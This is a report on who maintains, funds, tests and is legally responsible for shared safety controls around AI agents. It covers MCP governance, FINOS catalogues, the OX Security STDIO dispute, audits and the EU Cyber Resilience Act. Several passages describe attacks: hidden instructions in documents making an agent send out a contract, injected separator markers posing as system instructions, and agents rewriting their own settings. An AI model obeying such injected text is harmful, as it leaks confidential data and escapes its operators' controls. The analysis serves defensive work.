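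Microsoft supports its mapping to OWASP's agent risks with automated tests, which are good evidence that features keep working on the cases its developers chose. But when Microsoft introduced the toolkit for MCP, it reported how often safety instructions in a prompt were violated and didn't report the violation rate with the toolkit switched on. That missing rate, along with the share of ordinary calls wrongly blocked, would help a buyer much more than the mapping.

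Mappings between catalogues have a similar limit. FINOS's *Regulatory References* connects the framework to the EU AI Act, Canadian financial rules and the handbook that US bank examiners use, among others. A mapping between a control and an article of the Act means that somebody judged the two to be related. A bank can install the control and still not comply with the article, which may require more or apply to a different kind of system.

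### The case for a catalogue by sector

The best argument for a finance catalogue is that banks face the same regulators and gain little by interpreting their demands separately. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for managers adopting AI (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026). FINOS replied that turning such principles into separate controls at each firm "creates duplicated costs and non-comparable assurance". It asked the Board to recognise open, machine-readable control libraries as a legitimate way to apply the practices.

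Companies are duplicating work on agent controls. JPMorgan Chase told the Board that it was adapting its own governance framework for agents, with traceable actions, agent identities, least-privilege access and escalation for riskier actions. MI-18 covers all of these. Cowan's slides describe teams across the industry independently writing the same policies and runtime checks.

Shared lists also save vendors work. If 30 banks each send their own questionnaire to 40 vendors, the vendors have to fill in 1,200 questionnaires. With a common list, each vendor can prepare one set of answers, or 40 in all. The banks still have to examine their own configurations, because a product that is safe with one set of permissions may be dangerous with another.

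Firms need more than a common list to produce comparable evidence. FINOS wants shared descriptions of how autonomous an agent is, which kinds of action it can take and what controls surround it. Without those descriptions, if a bank reported blocking 99% of unauthorised calls, a supervisor could not tell whether its agent only reads account balances or makes payments. The same figure would be much more worrying for an agent that makes payments.

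FINOS also asked the Board to recommend records of decisions and actions instead of logs of a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning may not reflect what the model did. Such records would be closer to OpenTelemetry's tool spans. For the office agent, an auditor could check the recipient in the record of the tool call without interpreting the model's explanation.

Carter and Ellison quote a participant who thought that working collectively "increases the regulatory response certainty". That is plausible, since a regulator who has examined a control once may accept it more readily from the next bank. But acceptance isn't guaranteed, and a regulator could equally find a flaw that every bank had copied.

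### Duplication, delay and ticked boxes

There are now many shared catalogues, although they were meant to reduce duplication. The US Treasury has a framework for financial companies with 230 control objectives, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A bank in New York might consult it alongside the FINOS framework, several OWASP lists and the Coalition's 34 threats. The Board published its guidance in October, again with 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). FINOS's index of references makes it easier to move between lists, but somebody has to update it whenever one of them changes.

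Catalogues also lag behind the software. FINOS added its agent risks a year after MCP's launch. The Coalition's paper covers the MCP revisions of June and November 2025 and lists session hijacking and leaked session tokens among its threats. The July 2026 release dropped protocol-level sessions, so those entries now apply mainly to older servers and to whatever identifiers developers create in place of sessions. FINOS responds to this lag by publishing numbered versions, which at least lets an auditor establish what a bank knew when it approved an agent.

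Checklist compliance is harder to fix. A manager who has to report progress on 46 entries will tend to choose measures that complete entries quickly. Installing Microsoft's toolkit would let the manager mark several as done, even if nobody had loaded a policy file and the toolkit allowed every action. Participants in the security breakout at the London summit recommended that banks manage AI risks within their ordinary risk management instead of in a separate programme. That may help, because ordinary risk teams already have to test whether controls work. But participants also complained that many of those teams lack the expertise to understand language models.

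A small company with one office agent probably doesn't need a sector catalogue. It can read OWASP's ten MCP risks in an afternoon, decide which ones its agent faces and test the agent with an attack for each. A bank with hundreds of agents and several regulators would gain much more from FINOS's common names and shared evidence, if it attaches a test result to each entry it marks as complete.

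## Who maintains the shared parts and who fixes their flaws

A company that writes its own email rule can correct a mistake in it the same afternoon. If the rule depends on a shared protocol or library, the company may have to wait for the maintainers to fix the mistake, and may first have to persuade them that it needs fixing. Before relying on a shared control, the company should find out who maintains it and who pays them.

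### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic ran MCP for its first year. On 9 December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Two other founding projects were goose, Block's agent framework, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Agentgateway joined in June 2026 and OpenSandbox in October. *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes three more projects that joined in October: Agent Skills from Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI and OpenEnv from Hugging Face.

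Members fund the Agentic AI Foundation, and their benefits depend on how much they pay. The table uses the prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominations and a vote for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | Working groups, and nominations to some committees |
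| Associate, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | Free | Community work, without a vote |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold the eight platinum places, so no other company can currently buy a seat of its own. At these prices, these eight would pay $2.8 million in total. The 18 companies that were gold members at the launch would pay $3.6 million in total and share a seat.

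The platinum members also supply the technical committee, with one representative each, according to Nalley's *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026). The committee defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Its meetings are recorded, and anyone can watch. Nalley, who works at AWS, became chair of the governing board in February 2026, when the foundation had 146 members. By May it had 190, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

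The prices drew criticism within a day of the launch. Melvin Carvalho wrote on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model" (quoted in Cornejo, 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*). That description fits the governing board, but the board does not write MCP. It decides on budgets, investments, member recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A platinum member that wanted MCP to require human approval for outside email would have to convince the protocol's maintainers, like anyone else.

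However, the same person can hold both roles. Nick Cooper of OpenAI sits on the Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board and is a core maintainer of MCP.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

The Model Context Protocol's governance rules describe a hierarchy of maintainers. Ordinary maintainers each look after and make decisions for one area, such as a working group or the official software development kit for one programming language. Core maintainers decide what enters the specification and can overrule an ordinary maintainer by majority vote. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers.

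Both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-created MCP there, and Den Delimarsky, previously at Microsoft, joined him as a lead in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same announcement named Clare Liguori of AWS a core maintainer. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft spoke with Soria Parra, Liguori and Cooper at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* introduces Kurtis Van Gent of Google, and Nalley identifies Paul Carleton as an Anthropic employee. Of the eight core maintainers, counting the two leads, at least three therefore work for Anthropic and at least four work for other companies.

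These seats belong to individuals and have no term limits. According to the proposal that created the system, individual seats are meant to prevent capture by one organisation and preserve continuity when people change jobs (Model Context Protocol). A company cannot appoint a replacement when an employee with a seat leaves, but it can gain a seat by hiring someone who holds one.

Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it. In a group of eight, that means six votes, so any three members could block a change. The four from other companies could therefore block a change that favours Anthropic, but they couldn't propose removing the leads' veto.

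### From a proposal to a release

Suppose a bank wants MCP to require every web-based server that sends messages to demand a valid token. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a change like this needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal:

1. The bank's engineers persuade the working group for that area to sponsor the proposal. If nobody sponsors it within 180 days, the maintainers close it, although the engineers can revive it later.
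2. They build a prototype that reviewers can run. A design document without code is not enough.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments.
4. The engineers write the specification text and finish a reference implementation. Somebody also adds a conformance test, with a file that matches every MUST and SHOULD to a check or a documented exclusion.
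5. The sponsor confirms that everything is there and marks the proposal final.

The fourth step should discourage vague requirements. A rule requiring a token is easy to test, since the tester can send a request without one and see whether the server refuses it. The proposers of a rule that clients must obtain a person's consent would probably have to document why no protocol test could verify it.

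A proposal can become final before the official SDKs support it. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule that gives SDK maintainers time to catch up. New versions of the specification will generally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. The stages for the release planned for 28 September 2027 are roughly as follows:

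| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Late January | Planning begins |
| Late March | Core maintainers start their reviews |
| Mid-July | Soft freeze: every included proposal must be final, and the maintainers accept only fixes and clarifications |
| Mid-August | The leading group of official SDKs release test versions |
| Late August | Hard freeze: only critical security fixes and defects that would block the release, each approved by a full vote |
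| 28 September | Release |

If the bank's proposal missed the July deadline, it would have to wait eight months, until the following March. That is reasonable for a change that thousands of developers have to implement, but the bank would want its own gateway to require tokens in the meantime. The maintainers won't delay a release for a late SDK but will document the gap, so a company that wants to rely on a new rule needs to check whether its own SDK supports it.

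The maintainers can publish fixes for flaws in the SDKs between releases of the specification, as they did for the Python SDK in September 2026 and the TypeScript SDK in October.

### Who pays for the controls themselves

Banks can pay for shared work more directly through the AI Fund, which FINOS announced in June 2026. Its founding members are DTCC, which clears and settles US securities trades, and the banks Morgan Stanley, NatWest and RBC. According to FINOS's *From AI Principles to Executable Governance* (2026), all four sit on the fund's governing board, which sets priorities and directs investment. The fund also has a team of specialists and developers. FINOS did not give the fund's budget in the announcement.

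At this fund, the companies that pay also choose which work comes first. NatWest raised the problem of governing and monitoring complex agent systems, and FINOS built its loan-approval demonstration in response. A small bank with a different problem would have less influence, but it could still use the open-source code.

This arrangement has an advantage for safety controls because the members who pay for them also run the agents. NatWest, for example, loses the contract if the email rule fails there. Most of the Agentic AI Foundation's platinum members sell models, cloud services or agent products, so they may care more about how easily developers can connect a new tool. Bloomberg builds agents for finance, so its position is closer to the banks'. A fund run by users may therefore be more willing to pay for dull work such as testing adapters, although the AI Fund is too new to show whether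 its members will.

The Agent Governance Toolkit depends on Microsoft, which publishes the toolkit's specifications, including the one for its MCP gateway, on its own GitHub pages. Microsoft can therefore fix a fault without consulting a committee. It could also decide to spend less on the toolkit, and customers who had written rules for it would have no formal say in the decision.

### One design choice in many products

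In 2026 a dispute over MCP's local servers tested how these arrangements handle behavior that only one side considers a flaw. MCP can connect a client to a server on the same computer without using a network. The client starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output (STDIO). To add a local mail server, for example, someone gives the client a command, often in a settings file, and the client runs it.

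This becomes dangerous when an attacker can influence the command. Some applications let people add servers through a web page, and some coding agents can edit their own settings after reading a malicious document. The client may then run a program the attacker chose. The office agent's email rule would not stop this, because the program starts before the model requests any tool.

The security company OX Security found this pattern in many products and, in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, traced it to the official SDKs in every supported language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. OX made more than 30 disclosures and counted at least ten CVEs, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. It also ran commands on six live platforms and got a harmless test version of a malicious server listed in nine of 11 MCP registries.

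The strongest evidence is that OX showed the attack working on six live platforms. The headline figures are weaker evidence because the 150 million downloads include repeated downloads and applications that use the software carefully, and 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable instances. OX's table of CVEs lists ten products, two of which share an identifier. Three of the ten had patches when OX published the table.

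OX asked Anthropic to fix the SDKs, either by allowing only approved commands or through "manifest-only execution", which would presumably limit clients to programs declared in advance. OX had been contacting projects one at a time, and argued that one change to the SDKs would protect every project built on them. OX sells products that detect the pattern, which gives it a reason to present the problem as large but doesn't make the finding wrong.

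Anthropic declined. According to OX, it called the behaviour expected and the STDIO design a secure default, and considered checking the input to be the developer's job. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives part of this reasoning. The client starts the local server as a program that may have privileges similar to its own, so anyone who runs a malicious server has already let it execute code. Companies that want to confine a server have to do so themselves, because the SDK's transport "is not a sandbox".

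Others gave OX similar answers. *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, collects the replies. Google calls the behaviour of its Gemini command-line agent a known issue and plans no fix soon. The makers of Cursor say their tool's behaviour is intentional, because the user has to accept any edit to the settings file. flyingpenguin takes the agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about threats, but it could equally mean that several teams understood the design in the same way. A confirmation prompt does make a difference, since only Windsurf, of the five coding tools that OX called vulnerable, could be attacked without any user action.

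### Who was right about the fix

Anthropic has a good argument for leaving it to the application to check commands. An SDK can't tell whether the application's developer wrote a command or a stranger typed it into a form. Only the application has that information, and Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument supports putting the check there.

OX's own results also show that a simple list of approved commands would not be enough. The agent framework Upsonic already had one, but OX bypassed it through the arguments of the permitted programs npm and npx, which install and run software packages. FINOS makes the same point about interpreters in its advice on such lists. A safe list would also have to cover arguments and packages, and the right entries would differ between an office agent and a coding tool.

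But Anthropic's argument does not explain why so many developers made the same mistake. If 30 disclosures trace back to one function, telling each developer to be careful is a slow way to fix the problem. The SDKs could accept only commands hard-coded in the application unless a developer allowed others. Careful developers who need that option would write one extra line, and developers who had never considered the risk would get an error. Some existing applications would break after the update, so the maintainers would have to warn developers in advance.

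The changes reported after OX's first approach were more modest. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic updated its security document to recommend caution with STDIO adapters. MCP's security group lists isolating local programs as a topic it shares with the transports working group, and safer SDK defaults as a topic it shares with the SDK maintainers (Model Context Protocol). Soria Parra and Delimarsky also plan for local servers to use the same message format as web-based ones, sent over standard input and output. This would simplify the SDKs, but the dispute would remain as long as the client still starts the server by running a command it has received.

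OX took its request to Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware reported the refusal as Anthropic's, even though MCP had moved to the foundation the previous December. Anthropic was probably still the right organization to ask in practice, since both lead maintainers work there. The foundation's board had no authority to order a fix. An SDK maintainer could have added a check to one language's SDK without waiting for a proposal, but the core maintainers could have overruled the change by majority vote, and the lead maintainers could have vetoed it.

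### Ten separate controls or one shared control

OX's case shows how a shared part can spread a weakness, but separate parts have weaknesses too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company uses ten frameworks. If it writes a separate email control for each, every control has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. If it uses one shared control, more people will review the code, so the chance is 2%.

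| | Ten separate controls | One shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of frameworks exposed | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is exposed | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are exposed | 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion | 2% |

The shared control is better on average and gives the company far fewer bad years. But in a bad year, all ten frameworks lose their email rule at once. The better option depends on how quickly the damage grows with the number of frameworks exposed.

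If ten exposed frameworks cause ten times as much damage as one, the shared control wins, and it would keep winning until its chance of a flaw reached 5%. But the damage may grow faster than that. A security team may be able to search one framework's logs for leaked contracts in a day and have no hope of searching ten while an attack is under way. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number exposed, *k*. The average of *k*² is then

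separate controls: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5² = 0.725

shared control: 0.02 × 10² = 2

The shared control now does almost three times as much damage on average as the separate ones. To match them, its yearly chance of a serious flaw would have to fall from 2% to about 0.7%.

This calculation overrates the separate controls because it treats their flaws as independent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same kind of server-side request forgery in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. Each organization had fixed its own server. Developers who learn from the same examples and read the same specification can easily make the same mistake in separate code.

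If one percentage point of each control's 5% comes from a mistake that all ten developers make, the chance that all ten controls fail at once rises from almost nothing to about 1%, half the shared control's failure rate. The company then loses much of the protection that separate code gives against simultaneous failure, while the average number exposed is still 0.5, higher than with the shared control.

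Adding a different kind of barrier would help more than having ten versions of the same check. If the company's mail service also blocks labelled agent mail from leaving the company, and that block has an independent 5% chance of failing, both barriers would fail in 0.1% of years (0.02 × 0.05). The two barriers should have different maintainers and, ideally, share little code. If a framework hook and a gateway load the same policy runtime, a single flaw in that runtime could make both fail.

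### Fixes that do not reach everyone

One advantage of a shared part is that its maintainers can fix a flaw once for everybody. In September, malicious servers could exploit a flaw in the Python SDK to redirect login exchanges and steal credentials (The Hacker News, *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials*, 2026). The maintainers fixed it in both the older and newer release lines, with versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

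The project also tries to keep a fix in one language from exposing users of another. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others have it too, so they can publish the fixes together. Ten companies with separate email controls have nobody to do this. In the case of the five organisations with the same request-forgery flaw, a researcher happened to look at all of them.

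On 20 October the project published five security advisories for its TypeScript SDK. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *MCP-SDK* that three of them require developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. One of these three flaws could send one client's responses to another. On a server that handles contracts, for example, one employee's agent might receive the text of a document that another employee had requested.

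Another of the three shows that a shared library can fail to enforce a shared rule. MCP's authorization rules forbid accepting tokens meant for a different service, but the official TypeScript SDK accepted them in versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 and in early versions of its newer server package. Developers who assumed that the official code checked for such tokens were wrong, which may partly explain why WorkOS found the check missing so often. The corrected SDK performs the check only if the developer configures it.

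OX's claim that a change in the SDKs would "instantly propagate protection" is too optimistic, because developers have to install the new version and some have stopped working on their servers. The unmaintained servers that the NSA warned about include archived projects for reading file systems, controlling browsers and connecting to office software. An archived server can keep working for years, so a company may not notice that nobody will install the next security fix.

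The NSA recommends choosing supported projects, giving MCP servers the strictest code review a company uses, and running them locally where possible. It also suggests an internal registry of approved servers. For the office agent, the registry should record who maintains the mail server and when they last updated its SDK. If the maintainers have left, the company can usually copy open-source code and maintain it, but it will then take on work it had hoped to share.

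### Neutral hosting and large members

The foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, argues that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property", as Vaughan-Nichols reports. A neutral host gives competitors some assurance that the original owner won't change the terms once they depend on the protocol. MCP's code and specification are under the open Apache 2.0 licence, and contributors keep the copyright in their work. A Linux Foundation company must also approve changes to the governance rules.

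Nalley cites MCP Apps, released in January 2026, as evidence that this neutral structure works. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely, developed it together as a common way for tools to show forms and charts inside a conversation, and Nalley credits the structure for their collaboration. It may well have helped, but OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so the two companies could cooperate on a useful protocol without a foundation.

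MCP has a neutral owner, but its maintainers are not independent of the largest members. Anthropic employs both lead maintainers, and other platinum members employ at least four of the remaining core maintainers. These companies are partly subsidizing the work, since few volunteers could review proposals every two weeks and keep up with a protocol that changes this quickly. But this also means a company could hurt MCP more by cutting staff than by withdrawing its membership fee.

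The conflict of interest is stronger for safety controls than for an ordinary protocol. If Montenegro is right about cloud companies' incentives, a large one may welcome portable tool calls but not portable rules. It could stall those rules without voting against them by assigning its engineers to other working groups, because a proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days. This would be harder to notice in MCP's records of decisions than open obstruction.

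Smaller members can't easily fill the gap. In *A Stronger Voice*, published on the foundation's site in June, Pineda (2026) acknowledged that members arrived with tested ideas but found the path to contributing "foggy". A small company can join MCP's working groups for free, because technical membership belongs to individuals, but it still needs an engineer with enough spare time to attend meetings, build a prototype and answer objections for months.

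As a last resort, the open licence lets anyone copy the project and continue it elsewhere. This is much less useful for a protocol than for a policy engine. If a bank made its own version of MCP with mandatory approvals, other companies' mail servers would not work with it. By contrast, the bank could keep running its copy of Microsoft's policy runtime, with the same email rule, if Microsoft abandoned it. It would not need other companies to agree, but it would have to repair the adapters itself each time a framework changed its hooks.

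## Testing, auditing and legal responsibility

A company that uses shared code to enforce its email rule needs evidence that the code works. It also needs to know who will be responsible for the code if the draft contract reaches a supplier anyway. Four kinds of evidence are available, and people often confuse them.

| Evidence | How somebody produces it | What it can show about the email rule | What it can miss |
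|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Run fixed inputs and compare the results with the specification | The runtime returns "deny" where the specification requires it | A weak specification or a bad rule |
| Security audit | Experts search the code for flaws for a limited time | Which flaws they found and whether the developers fixed them | Flaws they overlooked, and any later code |
| Red-team test | People or programs try to get an email out | The control held against those attempts | Routes that nobody tried |
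| Certification | A recognised body vouches for a product or process | The product met the body's requirements | Anything outside those requirements |

### Passing a conformance test

Microsoft uses its conformance fixtures to compare the .NET and Rust versions of its Agent Control Specification. The comparison could catch one version reading a missing recipient as an empty string while the other treats it as an error. It would not catch the overly permissive rule in Microsoft's tutorial, because every version would allow the contract to be sent to the supplier and would therefore pass.

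The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers use conformance tests to sort their official SDKs into three tiers. Under the project's *SDK Tiers*, a Tier 1 SDK must pass every applicable test and have critical bugs fixed within seven days. A Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of the tests and have critical bugs fixed within two weeks, while Tier 3 has no minimum. If an SDK's tests keep failing for four weeks, the working group in charge can move it down a tier.

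Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* explains why the maintainers want tests as well as reference code. Developers translate the English specification into different programming languages, and SDKs presented as compliant sometimes behave differently. Reference code shows one valid reading of the specification, but a developer working in Rust can't easily use a TypeScript example to check whether the Rust version is correct.

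The maintainers require tests only for behaviour that the other side of a connection, or whoever runs a local server, can observe. They leave out what a client displays, how it works internally and general advice on hardening. Failing a check on a recommendation (a "SHOULD") produces only a warning. An SDK could score 100% even if applications built with it never show the employee a recipient or ask for confirmation, because MCP only recommends these steps. The score also reflects little about how a client starts programs on its own computer, which was the subject of the STDIO dispute.

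A single grade can be misleading when an SDK performs much better in one role than another. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an official assessment in August 2026, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned authorization. A company could reasonably consider this SDK for a mail server, but it could not rely on a client built with it to handle logins. The combined score of 77 out of 117, or 66%, does not accurately describe the SDK's performance in either role. The developers had declared the authorization failures in advance, and the SDK is in Tier 3.

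Even at Tier 2, an SDK can fail ten of those 50 client tests and still reach the required 80%. Since 39 of the 50 concerned authorization, all ten failures could be authorization tests.

The tests also have to cover the right requirements. Anthropic scheduled the first conformance tests for 23 January 2026, yet the official TypeScript SDK kept accepting tokens meant for other services until October. A tester could look for this flaw by sending a mail server a token meant for a calendar server and checking that the mail server refuses it.

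Wu and colleagues interpret a perfect score more cautiously than most vendors do. Their code for single-use grants matched every expected result, but they write that this does not show it is ready for production or secure in a real deployment.

### What auditors have found

Auditors can find flaws that no specification mentions. In May and June 2024, three people from the security company 7ASecurity spent 25 working days auditing OpenTelemetry's SDKs for Go, Java, C# and Python, and its Collector, the program that receives telemetry and passes it on. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for the audit, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund organised it. *Pentest Report* (Aranguren, Ortiz and Štampar, 2024) describes two high-severity flaws and makes five recommendations for hardening.

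Both flaws involved compressed data. The auditors compressed 10 gigabytes of zeros into 329 kilobytes and sent the result to the Collector, which unpacked everything, used up the test server's 32 gigabytes of memory and crashed. One form of the attack came from a fault in an outside library and needed no password, no matter how the operator had configured the Collector. A conformance test would probably have missed both flaws, because the Collector is supposed to accept compressed requests. The developers fixed the flaws, and the auditors confirmed the fixes.

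If a service that returns verdicts had the same flaw, one small message could stop all the agent's email. If the host fails open, meaning it allows actions when it gets no verdict, the message could instead switch off the email rule.

OpenTelemetry called the overall results very positive and reported that the auditors had praised its code. But the audit is two and a half years old and did not cover the widely used JavaScript version.

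Open Policy Agent, an engine that Microsoft's specification can use, has had at least two audits. Cure53's *Pentest Report OPA* presents six findings from August 2018. Trail of Bits' *OPA* (2020) lists ten from a two-week review, only one rated high. The default deployment had an insecure setting for when the policy check itself fails, a mistake that agent frameworks have since repeated. An audit of the engine doesn't cover the adapter that connects it to LangChain or the rule the company writes.

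Frameworks have had much briefer reviews. In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski examined 25 open-source AI projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and AutoGPT, spending four hours on manual code review for each. If OpenTelemetry's auditors worked eight-hour days, they spent 50 times as long. The reviews still found ten flaws specific to AI. In one, an application combined a stranger's text with its own instructions in a single string, without first removing from the stranger's text any markers used to separate the two. An attacker could type such a marker and make the model treat the text after it as a system instruction.

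Sixteen of the projects also had no policy for reporting security flaws, 19 did not scan their source code with security tools, and 20 depended on components with known vulnerabilities. Korczynski and Korczynski did not say which projects the ten flaws were in, so a LangChain user can't tell whether any were in LangChain. The projects may have improved a good deal since.

No commissioned outside audit of MCP's official SDKs appears to be public. Microsoft introduced its specification with conformance fixtures but without results from an audit or a red-team test. OX Security and other researchers have usefully examined parts of the MCP software, but they looked for particular flaws and did not work through an agreed scope. Funding exists for this kind of work. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, recently paid for an audit of vLLM, a program for running models.

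### Counting failed attacks

A red-team test comes closest to the question the company wants answered, which is whether someone can get the contract out. In Uchibeke's contest, all 879 attempts failed against a restrictive policy that software enforced at a hook. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence comes from

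(1 − *p*)⁸⁷⁹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.34%

At that rate, somebody who tried 1,000 times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation probably overstates the risk that the rule itself will fail and understates the risk from the rest of the system. A test of an email domain gives the same answer every time, so repeating a refused request achieves nothing. A route that avoids the test, such as an unguarded shell, would work on every attempt once somebody found it. A red team should therefore try different routes and report which ones it tried, along with the number of failures.

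### The Cyber Resilience Act

The CE marking on products sold in the European Union is often based on the manufacturer's own assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024, extends the marking to the security of software. According to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makers of ordinary products may assess their products themselves. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some of the products it lists as important or critical.

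The Act makes the manufacturer responsible for the whole product, including open-source parts that others wrote. It has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. The Act gives foundations as an example, so the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP probably qualifies.

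| Duty | Manufacturer | Open-source software steward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Assess the risks and meet the Act's essential requirements | Keep a documented policy that encourages secure development |
| Components | Check third-party parts; report flaws to their maintainers and share any fix | Encourage developers to share information about flaws |
| Support | Handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | Include the handling of vulnerabilities in the policy |
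| Flaws that attackers are exploiting | Report them, since 11 September 2026 | Report them if involved in development, from 11 December 2027 |
| Severe security incidents | Report them, since 11 September 2026 | Report those that affect the steward's own development systems, from 11 December 2027 |
| CE marking | Required | Forbidden |

BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* puts the maximum fine for manufacturers at €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

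Of the duties in the table, only the manufacturers' reporting duties apply so far. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Some maintainers had evidently been unsure whether the September deadline covered them. OpenSSF (2026), a Linux Foundation group for open-source security, reported that the European Commission had updated its guidance to confirm that the deadline did not apply to them.

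Suppose a vendor sells an office agent built with MCP's Python SDK. At nine on a Monday morning, the vendor gets reliable evidence that someone has used the credential-stealing flaw from September against a customer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the vendor must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday, a fuller notification by nine on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected customers. Under the Act, making the report does not in itself increase the vendor's liability.

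The case is harder when hidden instructions in a supplier's document cause the agent to send out a contract. People may disagree about whether a model's tendency to follow such instructions is a vulnerability in the product. But the Act's definition of a severe incident includes harm to a product's ability to protect confidential data, so the vendor would probably be wise to report the incident.

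### Who counts as a manufacturer?

If the company bought its office agent as software, the seller counts as the manufacturer. If its own developers assembled the agent from open-source parts for internal use, probably nobody has a manufacturer's duties, because nobody has supplied the finished agent to the market. An agent that a vendor offers purely as a web service may also fall outside the Act, which covers remote processing only where a product depends on that processing. A separate EU directive covers larger cloud providers.

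Microsoft could be either a steward or a manufacturer of its Agent Governance Toolkit, depending on how it earns money from the toolkit. The Act does not treat publishing open-source software as a commercial activity if the publisher makes no money from it, but it does if the software serves as a platform for selling other services.

Companies that lend engineers to MCP face similar uncertainty about whether they count as stewards. The Act exempts people and companies that contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. But the Commission's July 2026 guidance does not clearly rule out treating a company as a steward because of incidental support, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance Addresses Concerns Raised*.

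### Does the law favour one layer?

The manufacturer's duties apply to the whole product. A vendor can put the email rule in a framework hook, a gateway or both, provided it can justify the result.

An open specification could gain legal weight in the EU by becoming a harmonised standard. If a product follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A vendor that follows Microsoft's specification gets no such presumption unless a European standards organisation turns it into a standard and the Commission lists that standard. Until then, the vendor has to show for itself that its product is secure.

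If the EU's AI Act classes an agent as high-risk, the vendor can meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement by showing that the agent complies with the Cyber Resilience Act. The vendor still has to meet the AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness.

In April 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which offers advice rather than rules. In announcing it, NSA (2026) warned that accountability is hard to trace because agents are opaque. The agencies advise companies to introduce agents gradually, with explicit accountability and human oversight. Their recommended practices cover design, development, third-party components, deployment and operation, so every party has a role. However, the announcement doesn't assign any control to a particular layer or specify who is responsible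 when several parties share the work.

### Where to put the duty

If the contract leaks, each party can blame another. Microsoft publishes its specification under the MIT licence and the MCP maintainers use Apache 2.0. Both licences disclaim warranties and liability for damage. The framework's developers relied on those parts, and the company relied on the framework and could not have read every library underneath it. Whether the company can recover its losses will depend mostly on any contract it has with the vendor and on the law of the country concerned.

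The case for making maintainers liable is that they know the code, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. But they don't know which addresses belong to a user's colleagues or which mailboxes users have connected to the software. Many also give the code away, and might reasonably stop publishing it if they faced claims from thousands of unknown users. Companies that depend on the code would then have to maintain it themselves. The steward's lighter duties are a reasonable answer to this problem, but they leave an injured company with little to claim.

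Sellers are better placed to carry the duty. They choose the components and set the defaults, and they can spread the cost of testing across their paying customers. A seller can check that the hook runs before every tool, including the shell, and that the agent stops sending email when the check breaks. The Act largely puts the duty on sellers. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to the maintainers and deal with it in its own product. Under that rule, a vendor whose product let strangers start programs through MCP's STDIO connection could not just wait for Anthropic to change the SDKs.

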